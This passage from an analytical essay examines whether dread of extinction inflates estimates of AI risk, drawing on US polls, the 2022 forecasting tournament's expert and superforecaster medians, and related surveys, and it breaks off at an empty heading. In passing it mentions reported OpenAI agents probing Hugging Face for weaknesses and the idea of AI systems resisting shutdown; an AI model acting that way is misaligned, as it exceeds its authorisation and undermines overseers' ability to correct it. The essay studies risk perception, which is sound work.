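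Among people who used AI tools at least somewhat often, 63% were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons, at 70% and 69%. If the gap over AI came from a greater dread of extinction, frequent users should have been more concerned about nuclear weapons too. This suggests that the gap comes from something about AI itself, such as having seen what it can do.

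The results by age are less clear. Adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned about AI ending humanity, with no such difference for nuclear weapons or world war. But the gap was about as large for asteroids, alien invasions and several other causes, so young people's concern about AI may partly reflect a broader worry about extinction.

### When a named cause worries people more

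The same poll asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race before it mentioned any cause. 43% were concerned, fewer than were concerned about extinction from nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic (53%), climate change (52%) or AI.

These answers would be incoherent as probabilities, since one cause of extinction can't be more likely than all causes together. YouGov calls the result an example of the conjunction fallacy. The AI researchers' answers may have been another example.

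Worry doesn't have to follow the same rule. A parent may reasonably feel little when asked about accidents in general but a good deal when asked about the neighbour's unfenced pond, because the pond is easier to picture and the parent can do something about it. People asked about nuclear weapons may also think of wars that would kill millions without ending humanity, and their answers may include concern about those. The general question covers causes of extinction so remote that few people would worry about them, such as the death of the Sun.

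The order of the questions could also have contributed, because everyone answered the general question first and so had spent longer thinking about extinction by the time they reached the named causes. The 23-point gap between nuclear weapons and extinction in general is far too large to be due to chance, but AI's three-point lead is within the poll's margin of error.

A more recent pair of polls shows a similar pattern. In early 2026, YouGov found that 41% of 2,177 people were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. About a month later, 45% were concerned that AI would. That difference could easily be chance. But nuclear weapons are a technology too, and in 2023, 66% of people were concerned about them. People asked only about "a technology" don't seem to have considered each technology that might cause extinction. Naming AI can therefore raise the concern people report without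 making extinction any worse.

### Concern since 2023

Because wording affects answers so much, only repeated questions can show whether opinion has changed. The figures below come from YouGov's question about the end of the human race, except the one for late 2024, which comes from a survey with closely matching wording in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* The two figures for 2025 are from YouGov (2025).

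| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 (both polls) | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

Most of these polls had between 1,000 and 2,000 respondents and a margin of error of three or four points, so the small changes mean little, but the fall to 36% and the later recovery are probably real. After three years of rapid progress in AI, the share of Americans who were concerned was about the same as at the start.

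Extinction would have been just as bad in 2024 as in 2023, so its severity alone can't explain the fall. News coverage might explain it. YouGov first asked the question shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and concern may have faded as coverage of the letter declined.

Concern also differs between liberals and conservatives, which the overall figure doesn't show. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in 2026. Extinction would kill liberals and conservatives alike, so the stakes can't account for the difference. A more plausible reason is that the two groups trust different people, especially as President Trump has dismissed warnings that AI threatens human existence. But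 the split could also reflect attitudes to technology companies, or to the government that is supposed to regulate them.

### After the warnings of September 2026

Politico, CBS News and Quinnipiac published their polls during an unusual run of news. A researcher had just quit Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives", as Landymore recounts. His colleague Evan Hubinger had published his estimate of more than 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading companies to cooperate in slowing down, with support from Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman.

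These warnings may not explain the high figures that followed. Two YouGov headlines from that month describe growing concern, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, and the second article refers to a week of warnings. But Politico and Quinnipiac's questions about human survival had no earlier figures for comparison, so they can't show how much opinion had changed. On one question that Quinnipiac did repeat, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same as in March. If the news had simply made people more pessimistic about AI, that figure should have risen too.

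If people did come to think extinction more likely in September, testimony would be a good reason, especially from someone who had given up a job at a leading laboratory to warn about the danger. Reported incidents would be another. The Express Tribune's page about the poll links to a story about OpenAI agents probing the company Hugging Face for weaknesses before a major hack, and Quinnipiac mentions recent warnings about rogue agents. A person who raises their estimate for either reason is responding to evidence, even if too strongly.

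Vivid coverage could have raised estimates without adding any evidence. A week of headlines about everyone dying makes extinction easier to picture, which might make it seem more likely even to people who already knew every fact in the stories. Of the possible influences on the estimates, only this one would be a severity effect.

Polls can't separate these influences because people encountered all of them in the same news. Politico asked whether people believed the AI leaders who warn that their technology could kill humanity. About half thought the warnings were genuine, and 26% thought they were marketing. If people in the first group saw a greater risk, the warnings might be the reason. But people who already thought AI was dangerous would also find the warnings easier to believe, so that comparison wouldn't show whether the warnings had changed anyone's view of the risk.

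### Likely, but not a priority

One might expect people who really think AI will end humanity to treat it as an important political issue. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought humanity could go extinct because of AI but didn't rank it as important. If these voters are among the 27% who called extinction likely, only about 2% of the whole sample both expected extinction and put AI in their top two. So about 7% of those who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Because these figures are rounded, there may be no difference between the groups.

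Coleman and colleagues' study makes this harder to explain. Their participants thought the chance of extinction would have to be around 30% before preventing it became society's highest priority. Anyone who thinks AI will more likely than not end humanity puts the chance above 50%. So either most of the 27% in The Argument's poll meant something weaker by "likely", or people have trouble applying the 30% threshold they state.

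Other explanations could also reconcile the answers. A voter may expect extinction in several centuries, or doubt that any politician could prevent it. More immediate problems also compete for the top two places. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 71% of people were concerned about being able to afford groceries. Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. On this view, voters' belief in the danger is real but does not yet affect their priorities. Jain compares this to the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights in the United States. Polls had not shown how badly its fall would hurt Republicans until it happened.

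According to the UCI School of Social Ecology, people who thought that the end of the world was near and that humans were causing it supported more extreme action against global threats. Polls also show broad support for restricting AI. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 48% of respondents in Politico's poll favoured a pause. But respondents give up nothing by agreeing with a policy in a poll, and they can want safer AI for many reasons besides extinction.

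The low priority that voters give AI is therefore weak evidence that they don't believe what they say about extinction. Together with their contradictory predictions and the large effects of wording, though, it suggests that many of them have no settled probability in mind. Their priorities may be firmer, since Coleman and colleagues found that reasoned arguments did little to change how important people considered preventing extinction compared with other issues. If people form a probability only when a pollster asks for one, there is no earlier estimate for dread to inflate. Any effect of severity would then have to occur while they are answering, when the wording and the options also affect their answers.

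## The gap between experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. They had from June to October to make their forecasts, whereas people who answer an opinion poll may settle on a probability in seconds. The institute encouraged participants to write down and debate their reasons. Hadshar swaps the numbers of superforecasters and experts, but that must be a slip, because 88 superforecasters answered the questions about AI.

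The tournament had four stages and 59 questions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers next merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second round of debate, after which everyone gave individual forecasts again. The institute offered prizes for good written arguments, hoping that people would persuade one another, but few did. Karger and colleagues report that after four months neither side had changed the other's views much.

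### Scoring a forecast about extinction

Tournaments normally score forecasts against what happens. But no one would be left to reward for correctly predicting human extinction, and questions about 2100 won't be resolved for decades. For dates after 2030, the institute therefore used *reciprocal scoring*. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the other superforecasters and experts. They scored higher when their predictions were closer to what those groups actually forecast.

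*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains why this might encourage honest work. Suppose three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all write zero without doing any research. But if two of them know that the third always does the research, and expect careful research to lead everyone to the same figure, they have to do it too. In an experiment with questions that had checkable answers, forecasters under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those scored on the real outcomes. Both groups were more accurate than people who had no incentive to be accurate.

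Scoring forecasters on how well they predict other people's forecasts can't remove a bias they expect those people to have. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that a forecaster who thinks the others are too optimistic may report what she expects them to say instead of what she believes. They reply that people with strong forecasting records are unlikely to be badly biased, but those records come mostly from short-range questions. If dread led the tournament's experts to say 3% when their evidence supported 1%, the best prediction of the experts' median was still 3%. Inflating their own forecast also didn't lower an expert's score, because the score depended on what they predicted for other people.

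### The forecasts for AI

The table shows each group's median forecast for AI at the end of the tournament, and how many times higher the experts' figure was.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | Ratio | 35 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
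| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | Ratio | 200 | 37 | 7.9 |

Only 30 AI experts answered the catastrophe question and 29 the extinction question, so recruiting a few experts with different views could have moved the medians noticeably.

If the horror of extinction raises experts' estimates more than superforecasters', the ratio of experts' estimates to superforecasters' should be larger for extinction than for catastrophe. It is larger at every date. For 2100, though, most of the gap also exists for catastrophe. Experts' estimates are 5.6 times superforecasters' for catastrophe and 7.9 times for extinction, so only a factor of 1.4 is specific to extinction.

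That 1.4 is the ratio between the two groups' estimates of the share of AI catastrophes that would go on to kill nearly everyone. The medians imply a share of 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters, although individuals may have had other shares in mind. If the experts had used the superforecasters' share, their extinction figure would have been about 2.1% instead of 3%, still more than five times the superforecasters' figure.

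The experts may have had reasons for their larger share. According to Hadshar, some participants argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard logistically, and that an AI system would have little incentive to hunt down millions of people in remote places. Others listed possible means, including engineered pathogens and tiny self-copying machines, and pointed out that an AI system might need to succeed only once. Anyone who finds the second set of arguments more convincing should think a catastrophe is more likely to lead to extinction, regardless of how they feel about extinction.

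The shares for 2050 are much further apart, at 22% for the experts and 4% for the superforecasters. Extinction would be just as bad in 2050 as in 2100, so its severity doesn't explain why the superforecasters' share more than quadruples between the two dates while the experts' barely changes. The superforecasters may have expected AI to become capable of killing everyone later than the experts did.

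Comparing catastrophe with extinction could also miss a severity effect entirely. The tournament defined a catastrophe as killing about 800 million people or more. If that prospect is already frightening enough to raise estimates as much as extinction does, the shares would not show the effect of dread.

### Other disasters with the same death toll

The institute used the same two definitions for other risks as for AI, so the outcomes are equally severe in deaths. The nuclear figures below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, and the pathogen figures come from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. Each pair of medians for 2100 lists the experts' first and the superforecasters' second. The experts are specialists in the risk concerned, except in the last row, which covers experts of every kind.

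| Cause | Experts | Catastrophe | Ratio | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 29–30 | 12% and 2.13% | 5.6 | 3% and 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Nuclear weapons | 13 | 8% and 4% | 2 | 0.55% and 0.074% | 7.4 |
| Engineered pathogens | 7 | 3% and 0.8% | 3.8 | 1% and 0.01% | 100 |
| Natural pathogens | 7 | 0.85% and 1% | 0.85 | 0.01% and 0.0018% | 5.6 |
| Any cause | All fields | 20% and 9% | 2.2 | 6% and 1% | 6 |

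Ezra Karger said in his 80,000 Hours interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *#200* (2024), that even the superforecasters' 1% is a large probability for human extinction from any cause within 80 years. He cautioned that all of these figures could be too high or too low.

The death toll alone can't explain the gap between experts and superforecasters on AI catastrophe. A nuclear catastrophe would kill at least as large a share of humanity, yet the nuclear experts' estimate was only twice the superforecasters'. For natural pathogens, the experts' estimate was slightly lower than the superforecasters'. Something about AI, or about the people who study it, must account for the rest of the gap.

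The results for extinction are less clear. The ratio between the two groups' estimates is 7.4 for extinction from nuclear war, almost the same as for AI, although the Forecasting Research Institute describes the groups as most similar on nuclear war. If severity were responsible for the gap, we would expect equally severe outcomes to have similar gaps, as these two do. But extinction from engineered pathogens is just as severe, and its ratio is 100.

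The ratio also grows least for AI between catastrophe and extinction, by a factor of 1.4, compared with 3.7 for nuclear weapons, 6.5 for natural pathogens and about 27 for engineered ones. If the additional horror of extinction inflates experts' estimates, it seems to do so least for AI, the risk that first led people to suspect inflation.

The ratio of experts' to superforecasters' estimates can grow with severity even if dread plays no part, because disagreements about successive steps multiply. Suppose an expert's probability for a huge nuclear war is twice a superforecaster's, and so is the expert's probability that such a war would kill everyone. The expert's estimate for extinction from such a war will then be four times as high, though the two differ only by a factor of two on each step.

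The institute suggests that something like this happened with nuclear weapons, and that the second step was nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. Some forecasters thought even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would. One team noted that much of the research comes from people who have campaigned for arms control, and couldn't tell whether frightening models had led to the campaigning or the other way round. Critics of high p(doom) estimates have a similar doubt about AI researchers.

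The nuclear questions also include a much smaller disaster, the use of a single weapon that kills more than 1,000 people. For 2030, the experts' median for this was 4.5% and the superforecasters' was 4%, a ratio of 1.1. The ratio was 2 for catastrophe by the same date and 20 for extinction. It rose with severity, as it would if worse outcomes raised experts' estimates more. However, only four nuclear experts answered the question about a single weapon. Disagreement about nuclear winter could also produce this pattern, because nuclear winter has little bearing on whether one bomb kills 1,000 people but greatly affects whether a war kills everyone.

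The gap doesn't grow as steadily with severity for pathogens. Williams reports that the experts' probability of a natural pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity was 2.2 times the superforecasters'. The experts' probability was no longer higher when the threshold rose to 10%, but it was higher again for extinction. Forecasts about bioweapon attacks by 2050 also count against a severity effect. The experts expected more attacks that would kill at least 1,000 people than the superforecasters did (3.4 against 2), but fewer that would kill at least 100,000. The experts' median for the larger attacks was zero, both for attacks by states and for attacks by others, so some experts may just have rounded a small number down.

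Part of the hundredfold gap on extinction from engineered pathogens developed during the tournament. Between the surveys at the start and the end, the superforecasters' median fell by about a factor of ten and the experts' rose slightly, although the severity of extinction was the same in both surveys. But only 7 of the 14 biological experts answered the second survey, so a change in who replied may have affected the experts' median.

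The groups agreed on one terrible outcome. In a post on the tournament's broader questions, Williams reports that both gave about a 6% chance that, at some point by 2100, world production of the main crops would fall by at least 70% within three years. Most teams thought nuclear war was the most likely cause. A collapse on that scale would threaten billions of people with starvation, so if experts generally exaggerated the chances of terrible outcomes, they should have given this one a higher probability than the superforecasters did.

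The best evidence that severity raises estimates comes from individual participants. If it does, people who dread mass death more should give higher estimates for every risk that involves it. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Dread could explain this pattern, but so could a belief that civilisation is fragile or that governments respond badly to threats. Researchers would need a separate measure of dread to distinguish between these explanations.

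### Does severity matter more where people know less?

Someone who defends the severity explanation can accept that AI and nuclear war would be equally deadly and still expect a larger gap for AI. Under asymmetric loss, severity can raise estimates most where people are least certain, and AI is the most uncertain of these risks.

This reply can reproduce gaps much like the real ones. An expert and a superforecaster could have identical beliefs about both risks. Both think there is an 85% chance that the risk of AI catastrophe is 2%, and a 15% chance that it is 12%. Both also think the risk of nuclear catastrophe is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 8%. The only difference is that the superforecaster minds errors in both directions equally, while the expert thinks guessing too low is six times as harmful as guessing too high by the same amount. The superforecaster's best answers are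 then 2% for AI and 4% for nuclear weapons, and the expert's are 12% and 6.9%. The gap is sixfold for AI and less than twofold for nuclear weapons.

The forecasts for pathogens provide some support for this. The gap was larger for engineered pathogens than for natural ones at both levels of harm, even though the same experts judged both and the death tolls were the same. There is a long record of natural epidemics but almost none of engineered ones. However, experts on biological risks may know more than superforecasters about what engineering makes possible, and seven experts are too few for a firm conclusion.

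Nuclear catastrophe fits less well, because it isn't well understood either. No nuclear war has come near killing a tenth of humanity, so many forecasters started from a historical rate of zero. Others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki, or tried to work out how close the Cold War's false alarms had come to disaster. One team found that the choice of starting point could change the estimate by a factor of ten or more. With that much uncertainty, severity could have caused a large gap between experts and superforecasters, but their median probabilities of catastrophe differed only by a factor of two.

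Asking forecasters for a range as well as a best estimate would help to show whether the experts in the tournament shared the superforecasters' beliefs but leaned towards caution, or read the evidence differently. In the first case, the two groups' ranges for AI would be similar, and the experts' best estimates would be nearer the top. In the second, the ranges themselves would differ. The medians from the tournament are compatible with both explanations.

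Another test would be to ask both groups about something AI might do that is as hard to predict as a catastrophe but harmless, such as designing a probe that reaches another star. If the experts' estimates were again five or six times as high, the gap over catastrophe could be explained without dread. The tournament's closest question was whether there would be a self-sustaining colony in space by 2100. The experts gave it 12.5% and the superforecasters 3%, a ratio of about four. The question wasn't about AI, and experts of all kinds answered it, but few of them can have given a higher number out of fear. At least some of the experts' higher numbers therefore seem to come from a greater readiness to expect dramatic change, good or bad.

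The experts were also slightly gloomier about some mild outcomes. They expected 85% of Americans to call themselves happy in 2100, compared with the superforecasters' 87%. But they were more hopeful about democracy, expecting 55% of the world's people to live under autocratic governments by then, compared with the superforecasters' 65.5%. Neither result suggests that the experts' pessimism depended on how bad the outcome was.

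### People who predicted others well

Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The difference was especially large among the AI experts. The table compares each group's median estimates of the risks from AI by 2100 with the medians of its best-scoring fifth.

| Outcome | Group | Everyone | Best fifth at predicting others |
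|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 1.82% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |

Among these best predictors, the gap between experts and superforecasters shrinks to a ratio of 1.6 for catastrophe and 2.7 for extinction. Their estimates were also lower, by a larger factor for extinction than for catastrophe. Someone who believes in the severity effect might conclude that good judges resist dread, and that resisting it matters most for the worst outcome.

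The data are too limited to support that conclusion. The best fifth of the AI experts was five people, and they were good at predicting other participants' forecasts, not future events. Hadshar notes that superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting fellow superforecasters, and that the two groups did about equally well at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so they may simply have known each other's views.

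People also tend to assume that others think as they do. Someone who puts AI catastrophe at 40% and expects most participants to give a similar figure will do badly at predicting medians of 12% and 2.13%, even if 40% is correct. Karger and colleagues found that participants who took AI risk most seriously did overestimate other people's long-range forecasts of it, which could explain much of the link between high estimates and low scores.

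Forecasts whose outcomes are now known make it even harder to read the link as a sign of accuracy. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored participants on 38 questions with known answers. Their accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of the long-run risks. If good forecasters were generally less prone to inflate the chance of disaster, those with the best short-run records should have given lower estimates too. However, the 38 questions were about things like AI test scores and the cost of hydrogen, so they may not have measured the kind of judgment needed to forecast extinction.

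Karger and colleagues also found that the people most concerned about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They suggest that people look for evidence that supports what they already think, especially when nobody will soon prove them wrong. Dread could produce the same pattern, since the long-range questions were also about mass death. To separate these explanations, the institute would need to ask enough distant questions about harmless outcomes and enough near-term questions about terrible ones to compare the forecasts.

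### Low probability, high priority

In surveys before and after the tournament, the institute asked participants how they would divide resources among the risks. One question was about an extra $10,000, and another was about the time of 100 new researchers. In a third, participants were to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on preventing catastrophes.

Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share in every case except one. After the tournament, superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second on the $50 billion question. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI deserved less money than nuclear weapons overall but was receiving too little of current world spending. The other two questions were about additions to existing efforts, so a neglected risk could come first on those without being the largest risk.

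The superforecasters' own forecasts give another possible reason. They thought a nuclear catastrophe was about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Someone especially concerned with preventing extinction could therefore put AI first, even though the superforecasters gave extinction from AI only a 0.38% chance. The superforecasters could let the badness of extinction affect how they divided the money without letting it affect their probabilities. Even a 0.38% chance could have justified the experts' preference for AI, so that preference is no evidence that the badness of extinction affected the experts' probabilities.

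## Other explanations for the gap

Experts and superforecasters came to the tournament by different routes, knew different things and had learned different forecasting habits. These differences could have produced the gap in their AI forecasts even if nobody dreaded extinction.

### Who took part

The tournament's organisers looked for experts at organisations that work on existential risk, in university departments and in research laboratories, and they advertised on blogs and Twitter. From hundreds of applicants they chose the 80 with the most expertise. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective-altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. Many experts had therefore decided that these risks were serious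 before they gave their forecasts.

A group that makes up 42% of the experts can shift their median a lot. Suppose everyone who had been to a meetup gave a higher estimate than everyone who hadn't. The experts' median would then be higher than the estimates of about 86% of the experts who had never been to one (50 out of 58), compared with only about 55% for the superforecasters (50 out of 91). Real opinions don't divide so neatly, and the 42% covers experts on every risk, not just AI.

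The pattern across risks partly fits this explanation. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord, who helped found effective altruism, put the existential risk over the next century at 10% from AI, about 3% from engineered pathogens and 0.1% from nuclear war. Of these three risks, AI also had the widest gap for catastrophe in the tournament, followed by engineered pathogens and then nuclear weapons. But for extinction, engineered pathogens had by far the widest gap.

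Selection competes with severity less directly than it seems, because it can explain why a group contains many worried people but not why they are worried. If people who find extinction especially horrifying are more likely to make a career of preventing it, a sample of experts will, on average, dread extinction more than a sample of superforecasters. Selection could then bring a severity effect into the results.

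The gap may depend on who stayed in the tournament as well as who joined. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A forum commenter suggested that few experts would choose to spend months on forecasts, which superforecasters already do as a hobby, so the experts who persisted may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could end humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute saw hints of a difference in personality in a smaller project in 2023, where sceptics of AI risk spent longer on each question and met more deadlines than people who were worried about it. But it did not measure personality, and participants in the tournament gave more ordinary reasons for losing interest, such as the effort it took. Comparing the first forecasts of the experts who left with those of the experts who stayed would show whether leaving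 was related to opinions about risk.

Strongly selected groups can give high estimates. In a February 2026 survey, 59 people at the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, gave a median probability of 25% for "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", with answers from 5% to 95%. When AI Impacts put a similar question, without a deadline, to published AI researchers in 2023, the median was 5%. AI advanced a great deal between the two surveys, but the choice of people probably accounts for much of the difference.

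Even this 25% includes some probability of outcomes that may not be horrifying. One respondent put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was the larger risk, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. The respondents also leaned slightly towards spending less of their community's resources on AI takeover, which we wouldn't expect from people who inflate a number to win support for a cause. This preference is hard to interpret, though, because some people may have been thinking about which problems were most neglected.

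Skilled forecasters don't always give low probabilities either. Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting group whose members mostly had very strong records in public contests, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no catastrophe happened before such AI existed. That figure is the average of eleven members' estimates, which ranged from 3% to 91.5%, after dropping the highest and lowest. A takeover need not kill anyone, so it differs from the tournament's catastrophe. But 25% is about twelve times the superforecasters' 2.13%, and the difference in definitions probably doesn't explain all of that gap.

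Samotsvety also checked whether effective altruism had influenced its members, some of whom had joined through social connections. Among the five who had not been highly engaged in the movement beforehand, the estimated probability of takeover was 14%. These five gave a slightly higher probability than the whole group that AI would transform the world by 2100 (86% against 81%), so low expectations of the technology don't explain their lower estimate of the risk. With only five people, one unusual answer could have made much of the difference. But if the movement's influence is real, it roughly doubled the estimated odds of a takeover in a group with similar skills and reading. Even the 14% estimate is far above the superforecasters' numbers.

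### The numbers in the briefing

Participants in the tournament received background material that listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk. Four were 5%, and the others were 1 in 10, a range from 0% to 10%, and 0.05%. The experts' median for extinction was 3%, and a forum commenter doubted that its closeness to 5%, the most common estimate on the list, was a coincidence.

Both groups saw this list, so anchoring should have brought them closer together if it affected them equally. It could have created a gap only if it affected experts much more. If everyone started out believing the risk was 0.3%, an expert who moved six-tenths of the way to 5% would report 3.1%, and a superforecaster who moved a fiftieth of the way would report 0.39%. These are almost exactly the real medians, and the commenter suggested that superforecasters were better at resisting anchors and at noticing that most of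 the estimates came from one community. But the tournament did not test this, and the example requires a large assumption, that experts were thirty times as susceptible to the anchor as superforecasters.

The experts' forecast for catastrophe is harder to explain by anchoring. Their median of 12% was higher than every number on the list. Anchoring can't have taken them past 10%, unless they started from a figure for extinction and then added something for milder disasters. Many experts had also spent much of their working lives on these risks and had probably seen most of the estimates before.

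The list may even have lowered some estimates. One participant, who put extinction by AI at 22%, suspected that others had taken 10% as the pessimists' position and didn't want to seem crazier than the pessimists. To find out whether the list raised or lowered estimates, the organisers would have had to assign different lists to participants at random.

### Familiarity with the arguments

Perhaps the experts simply knew more about how AI could go wrong. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academics. They rated how well they knew several ideas from AI safety and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. One of the ideas was *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as avoiding shutdown. Of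 those surveyed, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The abstract states that only 21% had heard of it, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

People who knew more were slightly more worried. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. The difference was larger for *scalable oversight*, meaning ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than people. Among those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

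The causation could run either way. Learning how an AI system might resist shutdown could make someone worried, but a worried person is also more likely to read about it. People who work in AI safety learn the vocabulary on the job, and they tend to have been worried before they started. About 9% of the sample worked in AI safety, and they disagreed far more strongly than academics did with the claim that the risks are overstated. The overall correlation is so weak that these ten or so people could account for a good part of it. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and those interested in safety may have been the most willing to do so.

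Field also ran an experiment that could have helped settle the direction of causation. Participants each read one of four passages, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Nobody can learn a field from a few minutes of reading, so this is weak evidence against an effect of knowledge. The experiment is more interesting as evidence about fear. One passage was an emotional near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and another was a magazine article that never mentioned human extinction. Readers responded to the two in much the same way. If vividness alone made AI seem more dangerous, the scenario should have had a larger effect, though with about 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

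*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a more demanding test of knowledge, run in April and May 2023. It was an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the tournament. Most of the concerned group were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, or came through the wider effective-altruism community.

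The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century could be decisive for humanity, questioned specialists from organisations including Google DeepMind, and held regular calls with members of the other group. Half of them spent at least 80 hours on the project. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%. By the end, each side could summarise the other's best arguments in roughly the terms the other side would have used, so ignorance of the arguments can't explain the sceptics' low estimates.

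Differences in knowledge could still explain the gap in the tournament. The sceptics qualified for the project because their estimates were below 1% after months of discussion, so anyone the arguments had persuaded was ineligible. Most of Samotsvety's forecasters had read or skimmed a long report on power-seeking AI and discussed it over several weeks, and the group gave much higher probabilities. The member who organised the group's survey had expected far more scepticism.

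In the summaries, the sceptics' lists of the best arguments for concern were much more likely than the concerned group's to include precaution, the idea that we should take great care over a potentially terrible outcome even if it is unlikely. The concerned group mostly listed claims about the world: progress is fast, nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human interests, and competition makes laboratories careless. On the whole, people with high estimates did not attribute those estimates to the stakes. They could be mistaken, like the weather forecasters who raised likelihoods for severe impacts without realising it.

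### Expectations of AI progress

Someone who expects AI to advance quickly has a reason to think it could do great harm by 2100. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and so far their forecasts have been more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the tournament's forecasts with what happened on four tests of AI ability. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the result that occurred.

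| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups were surprised, but the superforecasters were more surprised. They had expected the Olympiad gold in 2035 and the experts in 2030.

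The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in green technology as well as in AI, but progress in green technology disappointed. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. For the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air, the experts forecast 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Fear of catastrophe does not explain why the experts were too optimistic about these technologies. They seem to have expected technology in general to move faster, as they did with the space colony. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate, so their accuracy on AI does not show that they understood it better.

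The two errors also help explain why the groups were about equally accurate over all 38 resolved questions, and perhaps why accuracy did not predict estimates of long-run risk. If expecting rapid change improves a person's score on AI but worsens it on hydrogen, the overall score can hide a link between good AI forecasts and high estimates of AI risk. A score based only on the four AI questions would be a better test, although that is a very small sample.

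Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in the tournament, guessed that about half of the disagreement about risk came from different views of how powerful AI would become this century. An effect of roughly that size is plausible, because in a later study by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts' own estimates of the probability of catastrophe by 2100 were five times as high for rapid progress as for slow progress.

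Other results suggest that different expectations about AI progress can't fully explain the gap. At the summit in February 2026, people who expected human-level AI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics and the concerned group gave similar probabilities that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with medians of 90% and 88% respectively. They disagreed much more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still need people.

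### Different starting points

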